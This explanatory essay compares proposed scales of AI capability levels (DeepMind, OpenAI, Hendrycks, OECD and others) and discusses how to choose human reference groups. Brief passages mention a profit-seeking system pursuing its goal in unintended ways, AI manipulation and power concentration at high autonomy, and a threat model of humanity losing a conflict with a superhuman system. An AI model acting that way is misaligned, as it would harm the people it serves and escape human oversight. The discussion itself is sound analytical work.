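# Intermediate capability levels as staged targets for AI development, and what a human-leader benchmark would mean

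## What capability levels are and what they are used for

A capability level is one step on an ordered scale of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. A level scale is the full set of levels and the rules for assigning a system to one. Most scales compare systems with people. For example, one level might require a system to do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and the next might require it to outperform 90% of skilled adults.

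Researchers proposed scales of this kind because they had trouble answering an older, simpler question, which was whether a machine had reached human-level intelligence. That state is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system that performs at or above human level over a broad range of cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about which tasks and which humans the definition should refer to. A superintelligence would go beyond AGI by greatly outperforming the best humans over a similarly broad range.

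### Early yardsticks

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a parlour game. A man and a woman, both out of sight, answer an interrogator's typed questions. The interrogator tries to tell which is which, and the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and it does as well as he did if the interrogator is wrong just as often. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an "average interrogator" would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes. The standard a machine has to meet therefore depends on the skill of both the man and the interrogator.

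Later versions of the Turing test changed what counts as passing. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that winning the $100,000 Loebner Prize would probably require fooling half the judges over thirty minutes, with sound and images as well as conversation. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that Turing meant the test as a benchmark and blames the press for making it one. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a language model (a program trained to predict text), passed the test in 2025, the result barely made the news, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

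Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed replacing Turing's imitation game with an "employment test" in 2005. AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and his 2008 lecture slides give meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer as examples. The passage in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* shows that he meant to measure progress by the share of such jobs that machines could do, so his test was already a scale of sorts. A job would count if machines were able to do it, whether or not anybody went on to automate it. MIRI leaned towards this test over its rivals but thought it unfair in one respect, because probably no single person could pass the vocational exams for a long list of occupations. A machine that passed them all would match human workers taken together, which is a much higher bar than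 matching any one of them.

Other researchers set targets below the level of an adult worker. Brooks set four goals based on children's abilities: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. CNET's *Sizing up the coming robotics revolution* quoted all four in May 2007. Each age stands for fairly specific abilities. A two-year-old can recognize an oddly built chair as a chair and judge whether a rock would do to sit on. An eight-year-old understands that a person who left the room before somebody moved a toy from one box to another will look for it in the first box.

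Brooks nevertheless refused to attach tests to the ages. He wanted informed people who had spent a long time with both the system and children to judge its general competence, because he expected that people would game fixed tests. A 2013 university press release headed "Computer Smart As a 4-year old" shows how easily an age can mislead, since it gave the whole machine an age based on its score on one kind of test. Slate (2013) explained that the researchers had given a standard verbal IQ test to a program built on a semantic network, a web of words joined by relations such as "used for".

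In a February 2023 post reproduced in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that cat-level and dog-level AI would have to come before human-level AI, and that the field was nowhere near even those two levels. By his count, the largest language models already had about as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as a cat's brain has synapses, yet a cat remembers, understands the physical world and plans complex actions. Language Log replied that cats cannot summarise the news. The reply is fair because LeCun's ordering assumes a single scale of ability with cats below people, whereas a language model can have some abilities that only people have and lack some that cats have.

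### Why steps replaced the single question

Chess is the standard example of a yes-or-no test that failed. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor", and as late as 1976 the statistician I. J. Good thought a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine ultra-intelligence very close. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could do nothing except play chess. People then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. According to Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thinks that whenever machines acquire an ability that once seemed uniquely human, people dismiss it as mechanical.

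Perhaps people were wrong about chess and learned something when Deep Blue won, in which case they were right to change the test. But outsiders can't easily tell an honest correction from a moved goalpost, which is awkward when money depends on the answer. Under the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, Microsoft keeps the right to use OpenAI's technology first in its products until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, and a panel of experts must verify the declaration. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Scientific American, reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work", so the panel will have to decide which people to compare the systems with and how much work counts as "most".

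Other definitions of AGI set different thresholds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects several, including one common in expert surveys that requires a machine to carry out most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and does not measure economically valuable know-how. A system could meet one of these definitions but not the others, so calling it AGI without naming the definition would not show which one it meets.

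A scale of capability levels lets people report partial progress towards AGI, not just whether it has been achieved. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, bases its scale on the standard levels of driving automation, which let regulators and carmakers discuss partly automated cars without first agreeing on what a driverless car is. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expressed a similar view in a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* He said he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time" and expected people to disagree about even the year it arrived.

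Dividing capability into levels does not end the dispute over where to draw the line, though, because each boundary between levels raises another yes-or-no question. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI as ways to settle claims, credits the DeepMind scale with making it harder to shift a single decisive threshold, but finds that no institution has a fixed procedure for revising the levels or the tests behind them. Whoever maintains the scale can therefore still move its boundaries when a decision depends on them.

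### The people behind a level, and uneven machines

A level that refers to human performance needs a reference group, meaning the people whose performance defines the level. It also needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a sample of people on the same tasks as the AI system. Google DeepMind researchers have chosen different reference groups at different times. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so only fluent, literate adults count for English writing. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The two groups would give similar results for reading a newspaper, but not for translating from Japanese. Most adults outside Japan would score close to zero on translation, so a very poor translator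 could beat the median of a representative sample.

AI systems also tend to have a jagged profile, with abilities far above human performance in some areas and below it in others. This description comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recounts that AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, which earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Mineault and Griffiths suggest in *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) that progress is concentrated where training data and measures of success are plentiful and stalls where they are scarce.

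Jaggedness matters because people rely on background knowledge about humans when they interpret human test scores. Someone who passes the bar exam can almost certainly also hold a conversation, remember last week and notice when a client is upset. Ernest Davis, in an analysis for the OECD, observes that the designers of human tests take such shared abilities for granted. An AI system may pass the same exam without them. A human-referenced level is therefore less informative about a machine than about a person, unless the tests also cover these abilities.

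### A description, a target or a limit

Someone who names a capability level may be describing a system, setting a target that developers aim to reach, or proposing a limit that developers commit not to pass until a stated condition is met.

The same capability level can serve as a description, a target or a limit, depending on what people have committed to do about it. Morris and colleagues define "Competent AGI" as performance at or above that of the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They placed the language models of September 2023 one level lower because they judged that the models met this standard for short essays and simple coding but not for most tasks. A company could adopt the same definition as a target and spend its budget on the tasks where its model still falls below the median. Several companies could adopt it as a limit and agree not to build anything more capable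 until they can monitor what such a system does.

That difference affects how far anyone should trust the measurement. A mistaken description misinforms its readers, but it can be corrected later. When a level is a target, developers gain from a reading that is too high and may train for the test, which is why Brooks kept tests away from his four goals. A developer who wants to continue past a limit gains instead from a reading that is too low. Timing also matters more with a limit, because developers who can measure a system only after training it may not learn about the limit until they have crossed it.

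Limits can also be defined without reference to people. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits that would be based partly on how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

### What "human-leader benchmark" could mean

One possible way to define a capability level is a human-leader benchmark, which would compare an AI system with people who lead organisations or states. No established test seems to have that name, and the phrase is ambiguous. How difficult the benchmark would be to meet depends greatly on how the phrase is interpreted.

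A human-leader benchmark could mean doing a leader's job as well as a human leader does, which is Nilsson's employment test applied to one occupation. The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman has proposed a related test, which is to give an AI system $100,000 and see whether it can turn the money into $1,000,000 over several months. Morris and colleagues liked the complexity of the task but thought it narrow, and they worried that a system rewarded for profit alone might pursue it in ways nobody intended. The test also omits most of what leaders do with other people. A fuller test would have to look at how an organisation fares under its leader, but that depends on many things besides the leader.

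The phrase could also mean having the abilities typical of people who lead. Researchers would give a sample of chief executives, generals or ministers the same tasks as the AI system and set the level at, say, the sample's median score. This version is by far the easiest to run, since neither the people nor the system has to lead anything during the test. But this also means the test doesn't measure leading, so a person can score as well as leaders do and still lead badly. And if leaders score only a little above other educated adults, the benchmark adds little to a baseline drawn from educated adults.

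Finally, "leader" could mean the best person in a field, such as the strongest chess player or the best translator or structural biologist. This is a best-human standard rather than a test of leadership, since a chess champion need not be in charge of anybody. A system could match the champion in every such field and still be unable to keep a cabinet working together, and a system that runs a mid-sized company competently could lose to every champion.

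Matching the best human in each field is also a poor candidate for an intermediate level. No single person could do it. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly exclude this kind of "superhuman aggregate" from their definition of AGI, and on Morris and colleagues' scale it falls just short of the top level, where a system outperforms all humans. It is also hard to measure. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to equal the highest human score in their sample, and noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. Such a sample also probably leaves out the best person in the field, such as the best living translator.

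## Choosing a scale: the main proposals compared

Anyone who builds a level scale has to decide what to measure, whom to compare the machine with and how many tasks it must pass to reach a level. The main proposals disagree on all three. Researchers at Google DeepMind graded systems by percentiles of skilled adults. OpenAI listed roles that a machine might fill, from conversation partner to whole organisation. Other groups scored each mental ability separately instead of using a single scale.

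### Percentiles of skilled adults

The DeepMind scale grew out of a review of nine earlier definitions of AGI, which ranged from the Turing test to the claim that the chatbots of 2023 already qualified. Morris and colleagues took six principles from the review. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so a machine needs neither consciousness nor humanlike thought to qualify. It should cover both performance (how well the system does a task) and generality (how many kinds of task it can do that well). It should count cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. It should rest on a system's demonstrated abilities, even if nobody has deployed it, which is also how Nilsson counted jobs in his employment test. It should use test tasks that resemble things people value outside the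 laboratory. And it should define stages on the way to AGI as well as AGI itself.

The resulting scale has five levels of performance, plus a zero level for software without AI. Each level has a narrow version, for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general version, for a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
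| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
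| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

Morris and colleagues call these placements approximate, and some are debatable. For example, they place Deep Blue at the 99th-percentile level although it beat the reigning world champion.

The reference group changes twice as the levels rise. Level 1 refers to unskilled people, Levels 2 to 4 to adults who have the relevant skill, and Level 5 to everybody. These groups are easy to confuse, and Morris and colleagues seem to do so when they rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. Under their own rule, they should compare it with people who can draw, and a program that draws better than most of the public may still draw worse than most illustrators. A system's level can also depend on who is using it. Morris and colleagues add that DALL-E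 2 may be only Competent in ordinary use, because most users struggle to write prompts that bring out its best work.

Percentiles also rank people without showing how far apart they are. If nearly all trained proofreaders catch nearly all errors, a tiny improvement could move a program from the 50th percentile to the 90th. In chess, the same rise would take a very large improvement. Two programs that each moved from Competent to Expert may therefore have improved by quite different amounts.

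A bigger problem is that the scale has no list of tasks. A Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on "most cognitive tasks", but Morris and colleagues do not name the tasks, set the share that a system must pass or decide whether some, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. They deliberately left this open because they thought the work too complex for one group and wanted other disciplines and organisations to take part. In one place they treat a majority of the tasks as enough for practical purposes, but in another they expect the required share to be very high, though below 100 per cent because people are uneven too. A system that passed 60 per cent of the tasks would therefore qualify as Competent only under the first standard.

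*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification. It raises a further concern about independence, because choosing benchmarks, certifying results and making any later revisions all remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scale. The scale would grade Google's own chatbots, among other systems.

Morris and colleagues offer a partial answer. A critic can show that a system falls short of a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. They also want a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general system might do. Adding tasks would also make it harder to train for the test. For now, the scale is more useful for rejecting a claim to have reached a level than for confirming one.

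Generality is a separate problem because the scale has only one narrow column and one general column. A system that handles a third of all cognitive tasks well fits neither. The language models of 2023 appear in both, as Competent Narrow AI for a few tasks and as Emerging AGI overall, and readers can easily miss one of the two ratings. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which compares the AGI debate with research on human intelligence testing, mentions only the narrow rating and reports that Morris and colleagues denied these models any level of genuine AGI.

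*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades generality in steps instead of dividing systems into narrow and general. Generality is one of four dimensions it uses to describe AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals with limited outside control. In fairness to the DeepMind scale, Morris and colleagues already treat generality as a matter of degree, since they define it as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given threshold. They also recommend that developers publish the mixture of levels that a model reaches. If a developer reported, for example, that a model was Expert on 20 per cent of tasks and Competent on another 45 per cent, the scale's separate columns for narrow and general systems would hardly matter.

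### Why autonomy needs its own scale

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale of six levels, because performance and generality don't determine how much a system does without supervision. At the lowest level, a human does everything. At the next five, the AI is a tool for routine sub-tasks, a consultant that a human calls on, an equal collaborator, an expert that leads while a human guides it, and finally a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but people can still choose a lower one. For example, a driving examiner would want the candidate to drive even if the car could drive itself anywhere.

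Keeping the two scales separate matters for assessing risk, because a very capable model that only answers questions presents different dangers from a weaker one with access to a bank account. Morris and colleagues, for example, associate over-trust and targeted manipulation with the consultant role, and concentration of power with full autonomy.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take this separation further. They adapt their six autonomy levels from the standard levels for self-driving vehicles and add a dimension called efficacy, which combines how much an agent can change with where it acts. An agent with limited powers in the physical world scores 3 out of 5, as does one with intermediate powers that can affect the world only through human intermediaries. An agent that can only observe scores zero wherever it acts. Their scale for goal complexity runs from having no goal, through pursuing one simple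 goal and breaking a hard one into parts, to generating new goals without limit. They suggest that the length of the tasks an agent can complete, relative to human effort, could serve as a rough measure of goal complexity.

None of the steps for autonomy, efficacy or goal complexity refers to a group of people. A grade can also change while the model stays the same, because a company can give the model new tools or move it to a setting where mistakes have worse consequences. The top of the scale isn't a target either, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless developers have contained the system's efficacy, robustly aligned the system and significantly limited its capabilities.

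### Roles in the economy

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had drawn up its own five-level scale. The company presented it to employees at an all-hands meeting, according to *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024). Level 1 is the conversational chatbot. Level 2, "Reasoners", covers systems that do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. Level 3 systems are agents that can take actions, Level 4 systems can aid in invention, and Level 5 systems can do the work of an organisation. Executives reportedly told staff that OpenAI was at Level 1 and close to Level 2.

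The scale refers to people only at Level 2, as holders of doctorates, and at Level 5, as members of organisations. The reported descriptions of agents and inventors include no reference group, and Goldman's account includes no test for any level. The list does not include the term AGI, although developing AGI safely is OpenAI's founding mission. Goldman could not tell whether AGI would arrive at Level 4, Level 5 or an unannounced Level 6. Morris and colleagues had earlier matched OpenAI's charter definition of AGI to their own fourth level, where a system does at least as well as 99 per cent of skilled adults, but nothing in OpenAI's five reported levels corresponds to that standard.

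One objection is that the upper levels already describe superintelligence. A large organisation can design an airliner or run a hospital system, but no single person can. A machine that did the same work would greatly outperform every individual. It would resemble what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, in which many lesser intellects together achieve far more than any one of them. Level 4 may also exceed human ability, if "invention" means finding what human inventors have failed to find.

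The objection depends on which organisations and inventions OpenAI had in mind, which the reported wording leaves open. Two people with a van can be a removals firm, and ordinary engineers often patent small improvements. If Level 5 includes organisations as simple as that firm, a system could reach it without being superhuman at anything, but if it means organisations like an airliner manufacturer, the last step on the scale is enormous.

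A more basic difficulty is that a system might not reach OpenAI's levels in order. The removals firm doesn't need anyone with a doctorate and probably doesn't invent anything, so a machine could conceivably run it while failing at Levels 2 and 4. A percentile scale guarantees the order, since anyone at the 90th percentile has also passed the 50th. OpenAI's levels describe different kinds of achievement. Conversation is a way of using a system, reasoning is an ability, and taking actions depends partly on what the company allows the system to do.

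The word "agent" is also too loosely defined to mark a boundary. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition. They quote OpenAI, which defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which emphasises that the model directs its own processes and use of tools. A chatbot that calls a calculator, a program that spends a day on a project and one that improves with experience could all count as agents, though they would need very different tests.

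A charitable reading is that the five levels were a rough plan for staff, listed in the order OpenAI expected to build them. Such a plan doesn't need a strict logic. But on that reading, outsiders who hear that a system has reached Level 3 learn more about OpenAI's progress through its plan than about how the system compares with any person.

### Profiles of mental abilities

Psychologists have faced a version of this problem for over a century, because people's abilities are uneven too. They usually give many people many tests and see which scores rise and fall together, since those tests probably draw on a common ability. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which came out of such work, divides general intelligence into broad abilities and each of those into narrow ones. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using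 this literature.

Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception. They took ten broad abilities from the theory: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. Each is worth up to ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5 scored 57. The points are for tasks solved, so GPT-5's score does not mean it beat 57 per cent of adults.

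The breakdown is more informative than the total. Of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, seven came from on-the-spot reasoning, six from mathematics, four from reading and writing, two from working memory and one from general knowledge. The other ten, a third of the apparent progress towards AGI, came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. The scores for speed and for storing and retrieving long-term memories did not change.

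No later scores seem to exist. In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and we can't infer how GPT-5's successors would score from its 57. Newer scores may be missing partly because scoring takes work. The definition consists of task descriptions and examples, not an automatic test, so models must be graded by hand. Anyone can do this, but different graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues defend this approach as more robust than a fixed set of questions, because graders can use the best tests available at the time and reword questions that a model may have seen in training.

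The standard of a "well-educated adult" is also higher than it sounds. The sample questions include the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and an integral from first-year calculus, and other tasks require keeping a musical beat. Many graduates would fail several of these. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a score of 100 represents someone highly proficient in every area, which a college degree does not guarantee. They also concede that their examples are specific to English and that other weightings would be reasonable. They warn that a model could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia, storing no new memories, so they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

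### Does it matter how a system does a task?

Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has an ability or is working around its absence. They call the workarounds "capability contortions". For example, a developer can make up for missing long-term memory by feeding a model an enormous amount of text at once, or make up for unreliable recall by letting it search the web. They think these fixes hide weaknesses that show up again on longer jobs, such as work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

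This is in tension with Morris and colleagues' first principle, that only capabilities count and not the processes behind them. If a system with a search engine answers every history question correctly, a user has little reason to care where the answers came from. But search fails when a colleague asks about yesterday's meeting, which no search engine has indexed, and the missing ability then shows up as a missing capability. A varied enough set of tasks should therefore catch most of what Hendrycks and colleagues worry about without anybody inspecting the process, though such a set is hard to build.

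Burnell and colleagues take a middle position in Google DeepMind's 2026 framework. Like Morris and colleagues, they assess what a system accomplishes rather than how it works, and they would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They recognise that this makes intelligence depend partly on equipment, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator, and that a memory test means little if the system can look up the answers. They would therefore decide which tools to allow for each test and give the human participants the same ones.

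The framework from Burnell and colleagues also has ten faculties, by coincidence, but the list is different. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Mathematics, which is a tenth of the score for Hendrycks and colleagues, is not a separate faculty. Neither is speed, which Burnell and colleagues would measure separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Hendrycks and colleagues, in turn, have no single domain for social ability and spread it across several. A developer could therefore gain or lose a good deal depending on which list is chosen.

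Assessment under the DeepMind framework takes three steps. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, with private questions and an independent audit. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each faculty. The result is a percentile profile with no named levels and no overall score.

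According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks, while one above the median in all ten would probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anybody in the sample. Requiring a given level in all ten faculties is much stricter than Morris and colleagues' "most cognitive tasks", since a system with a single weak faculty would fall short.

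The 2026 framework, which shares some researchers with the earlier paper, partly answers the complaint about missing tasks by supplying categories and a procedure, but it does not yet supply the tests. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and the profiles in their paper describe hypothetical systems. They also criticize earlier benchmarks, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with people. That criticism seems fair because, although Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed tests designed for people, their 100 points represent mastery of a list of tasks rather than the measured performance of a group.

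Some researchers have tried to turn profiles back into levels. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory, tool use and social interaction. A system's score in a family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family, and it reaches a level only if it passes that level's threshold in every family. This prevents a high mathematics score from compensating for a lack of memory, but a single badly designed test can keep a system at a low level. The level labelled "AGI" requires sustained, autonomous self-improvement across diverse tests, which is very different from what is expected of a well-educated adult.

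### The OECD's nine ladders

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, combined profiles with levels in another way. Over 50 experts worked for five years on its AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025. The indicators cover nine domains: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; critical thinking and metacognition; memory, knowledge and learning; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. The last two include physical abilities that the DeepMind scale and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out. The OECD omitted a draft tenth indicator, for consciousness, from the release.

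Each domain has five levels with written descriptions. In social interaction, a Level 3 system can coordinate turn-taking at a road junction, and a Level 4 system can attract a waiter's attention or decide when to interrupt a group. The OECD's experts put both ChatGPT-4o and Sony's AIBO robot at Level 2 in this domain. ChatGPT had a strong social memory but no body or sense of identity. AIBO was worse at solving social problems, though it had a body and a basic identity. In language, the experts placed the most advanced models at about Level 3.

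Even within one domain, a single level can hide uneven abilities. In problem solving, language models can take on problems stated in everyday words, which is a Level 3 skill, but the experts judged them brittle and closer to Level 1 in the kinds of problems they could handle. Older planning programs are at Level 2, even though they are superhuman at well-defined jobs such as logistics.

The levels' relation to human ability is less clear than the format suggests. Level 5 marks full human capacity, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Introducing OECD AI Capability Indicators*, an EU guide. But it also includes abilities no person has. Level 5 in language includes picking up any language on the fly from small datasets, and Level 5 in social interaction requires unlimited social memory. The bottom levels are also hard to relate to human ability, since keyword search, the typical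 Level 1 language task, doesn't correspond to any group of people. Some descriptions specify how developers update the system. In places, the levels follow successive generations of software more closely than degrees of human skill.

The OECD published the indicators as a beta version and expects to revise them with AI researchers and psychologists. It acknowledges that the advanced levels often lack adequate benchmarks. Experts therefore have to judge whether a system has reached those levels.

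### Steps beyond the human range

Percentiles can't distinguish between systems that outperform every human. A program slightly better than the best living scientist and one that could outmanoeuvre every government on Earth would both be at Level 5 on the DeepMind scale. *Four Phases of AGI*, an essay for policymakers without a technical background, does divide this upper range. Its phases are below-human AGI, human-level AGI, moderately superhuman AGI and superintelligent AGI. But its human-level phase might cover everything from Competent to Expert on the DeepMind scale.

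The essay's argument for the extra step is that large companies and governments employ between hundreds of thousands and tens of millions of people, so there may be a wide gap between outcompeting one person and outcompeting society. Between those points, humans might still regulate AI systems somewhat as they regulate corporations. A scale that goes straight from human level to superintelligence omits this possible stage.

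The final boundary is based on the balance of power between humanity and the AI system. Humanity would win a conflict with a below-human system and probably with a human-level one. A conflict with a moderately superhuman system could go either way, and humanity would lose to a superintelligent one. Policymakers would most want to know who would win, but nobody could safely test it. A system's power would also depend on its access to money, machines and networks, so the boundary could move even if the system's abilities stayed the same. The essay describes its phases as blurry bands and does not offer a way to determine which phase a given model is in.

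### The scales side by side

| Scale | What it measures | Reference group | Number of levels | Does a test exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Performance and generality on cognitive tasks; autonomy separately | Unskilled people, then skilled adults, then all humans | Five, plus a zero level | No |
| OpenAI's levels, as reported by Goldman | Roles from chatbot to organisation | A person with a doctorate at Level 2; an organisation at Level 5 | Five | None reported |
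| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive domains | A well-educated adult | None; a score out of 100 | Yes, graded by hand |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten cognitive faculties | A broad sample of adults | None; a percentile for each faculty | In part; several faculties lack good tests |
| OECD | Nine cognitive, social and physical domains | The range of human abilities used in jobs | Five in each domain | In part; many upper levels lack benchmarks |
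| *Four Phases of AGI* | General capability and, at the top, power | Individual humans, then humanity as a whole | Four | No |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality of agents | None for the first three | Separate steps on each dimension | No |

### What speaks for each type

Percentiles are easy to understand and check. Anybody with enough translators can test whether a system is "at least as good as half of trained translators." The same wording works for a single skill and for a broad range, and the levels come in a fixed order. However, each skill needs its own comparison group of skilled people, so percentiles are most convincing for one occupation or task at a time. A claim about "most cognitive tasks" requires a list of those tasks, which Morris and colleagues did not write.

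Profiles are better for finding a system's weaknesses. A developer who sees a zero for storing memories knows where to work, and a customer knows what not to rely on. But a profile describes abilities, and people mostly want to know about results. Burnell and colleagues admit that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world work performance. Morris and colleagues also want researchers to check that psychological tests suit computing systems before relying on the tests.

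Role-based scales judge a machine by whether it can do a whole job. A machine that can do all of an accountant's work must have the memory, tact and common sense the work requires, or adequate substitutes, even if nobody thought to test for them. This is an advantage over profiles, which measure only the abilities their designers remembered to include. But success in a job also depends on tools, laws and customers' willingness to deal with a machine. Morris and colleagues object that economic value may miss parts of intelligence, although they allow that it might capture some indirectly, as when emotional intelligence helps someone succeed as a chief executive.

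A profile can also be a starting point for claims about roles. In a later paper, the OECD compares its nine indicators with the requirements of occupations and calculates an "AI Capability Gap" for each. A small gap means current systems come close to the abilities the job needs. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative support jobs had the smallest gaps. The method can assess a job before any machine has done it, but any mistake in rating a system's social skills carries over to every occupation that requires them. That would be a particular problem for a leader's job, since the OECD found relatively few benchmarks that address the full complexity of social interaction.

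## Choosing the humans and measuring them

Most of these scales compare machines with people, so someone has to choose the people and measure what they can do. The choice can greatly change how a machine ranks. When one researcher compared GPT-4's score on the American bar exam with the scores of different groups of test-takers, its rank fell by more than forty percentile points, although its score stayed the same.

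### Whom a level refers to

The adult population as a whole is a poor reference group for a skill that few people learn, as the example of translating from Japanese showed. Measured against that group, a program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays would count as human-level if it did only slightly better than guessing. The group works better for abilities that almost everyone picks up, such as following a conversation or finding a bus in a timetable.

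Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose grading each task by the share of the whole world population who could do it, even when the skill is rare. If that share is p, the task's level is −log(p), and they estimate the base of the logarithm separately for each ability. With a base of 10, a task that one person in ten could do is at level 1, and one that one in a thousand could do is at level 3. A system's level then shows how rare its ability is among people, so the X-ray program would get no credit for matching people who can't do the task.

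Nobody has given these tasks to a sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues start from published results, including international tests of schoolchildren. They give a language model a description of the people who took a test and the share who answered correctly, then ask it to estimate how the world's population would have done. To check the method, they predicted a full sample's results from part of that sample, and the best version made only small errors. But everyone in that check had taken one of the tests, so it can't show how accurate the estimates are for, say, adults who left school at age ten.

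Burnell and colleagues propose a sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This is a compromise between covering the full range of human ability and predicting how systems would do in real situations, which often call for abilities that people develop fully only as adults and through schooling. The sample is sensible for testing memory or attention, but not for testing how well systems read X-rays.

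For a trade or profession, a capability level is usually more informative if it compares the program with people who practise it, as the middle levels of the scale by Morris and colleagues do. A program that matches the median radiologist is about as good as somebody a hospital could hire. Researchers still have to decide who counts as a practitioner. If they include family doctors who occasionally look at an X-ray, the program's percentile will probably rise even though the program hasn't changed.

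An expert standard narrows the group further, perhaps to radiologists who specialise in the chest. Experts also make mistakes and differ from one another. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, Romero and colleagues report that experts in the relevant field average about 70 per cent and that leading models scored 85 to 88 per cent. A model can beat the average expert by that margin and still do worse than the best one. Setting the level at the best living person would remove this ambiguity, but few activities have rankings as thorough as those in chess, and nobody knows who in the world reads chest X-rays best.

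The right comparison group depends on the decision. A hospital with its own radiologists should compare the program with them, while a rural clinic without any should compare it with the nurse who would otherwise look at the film. The same program could be a bad choice for the hospital and a good one for the clinic.

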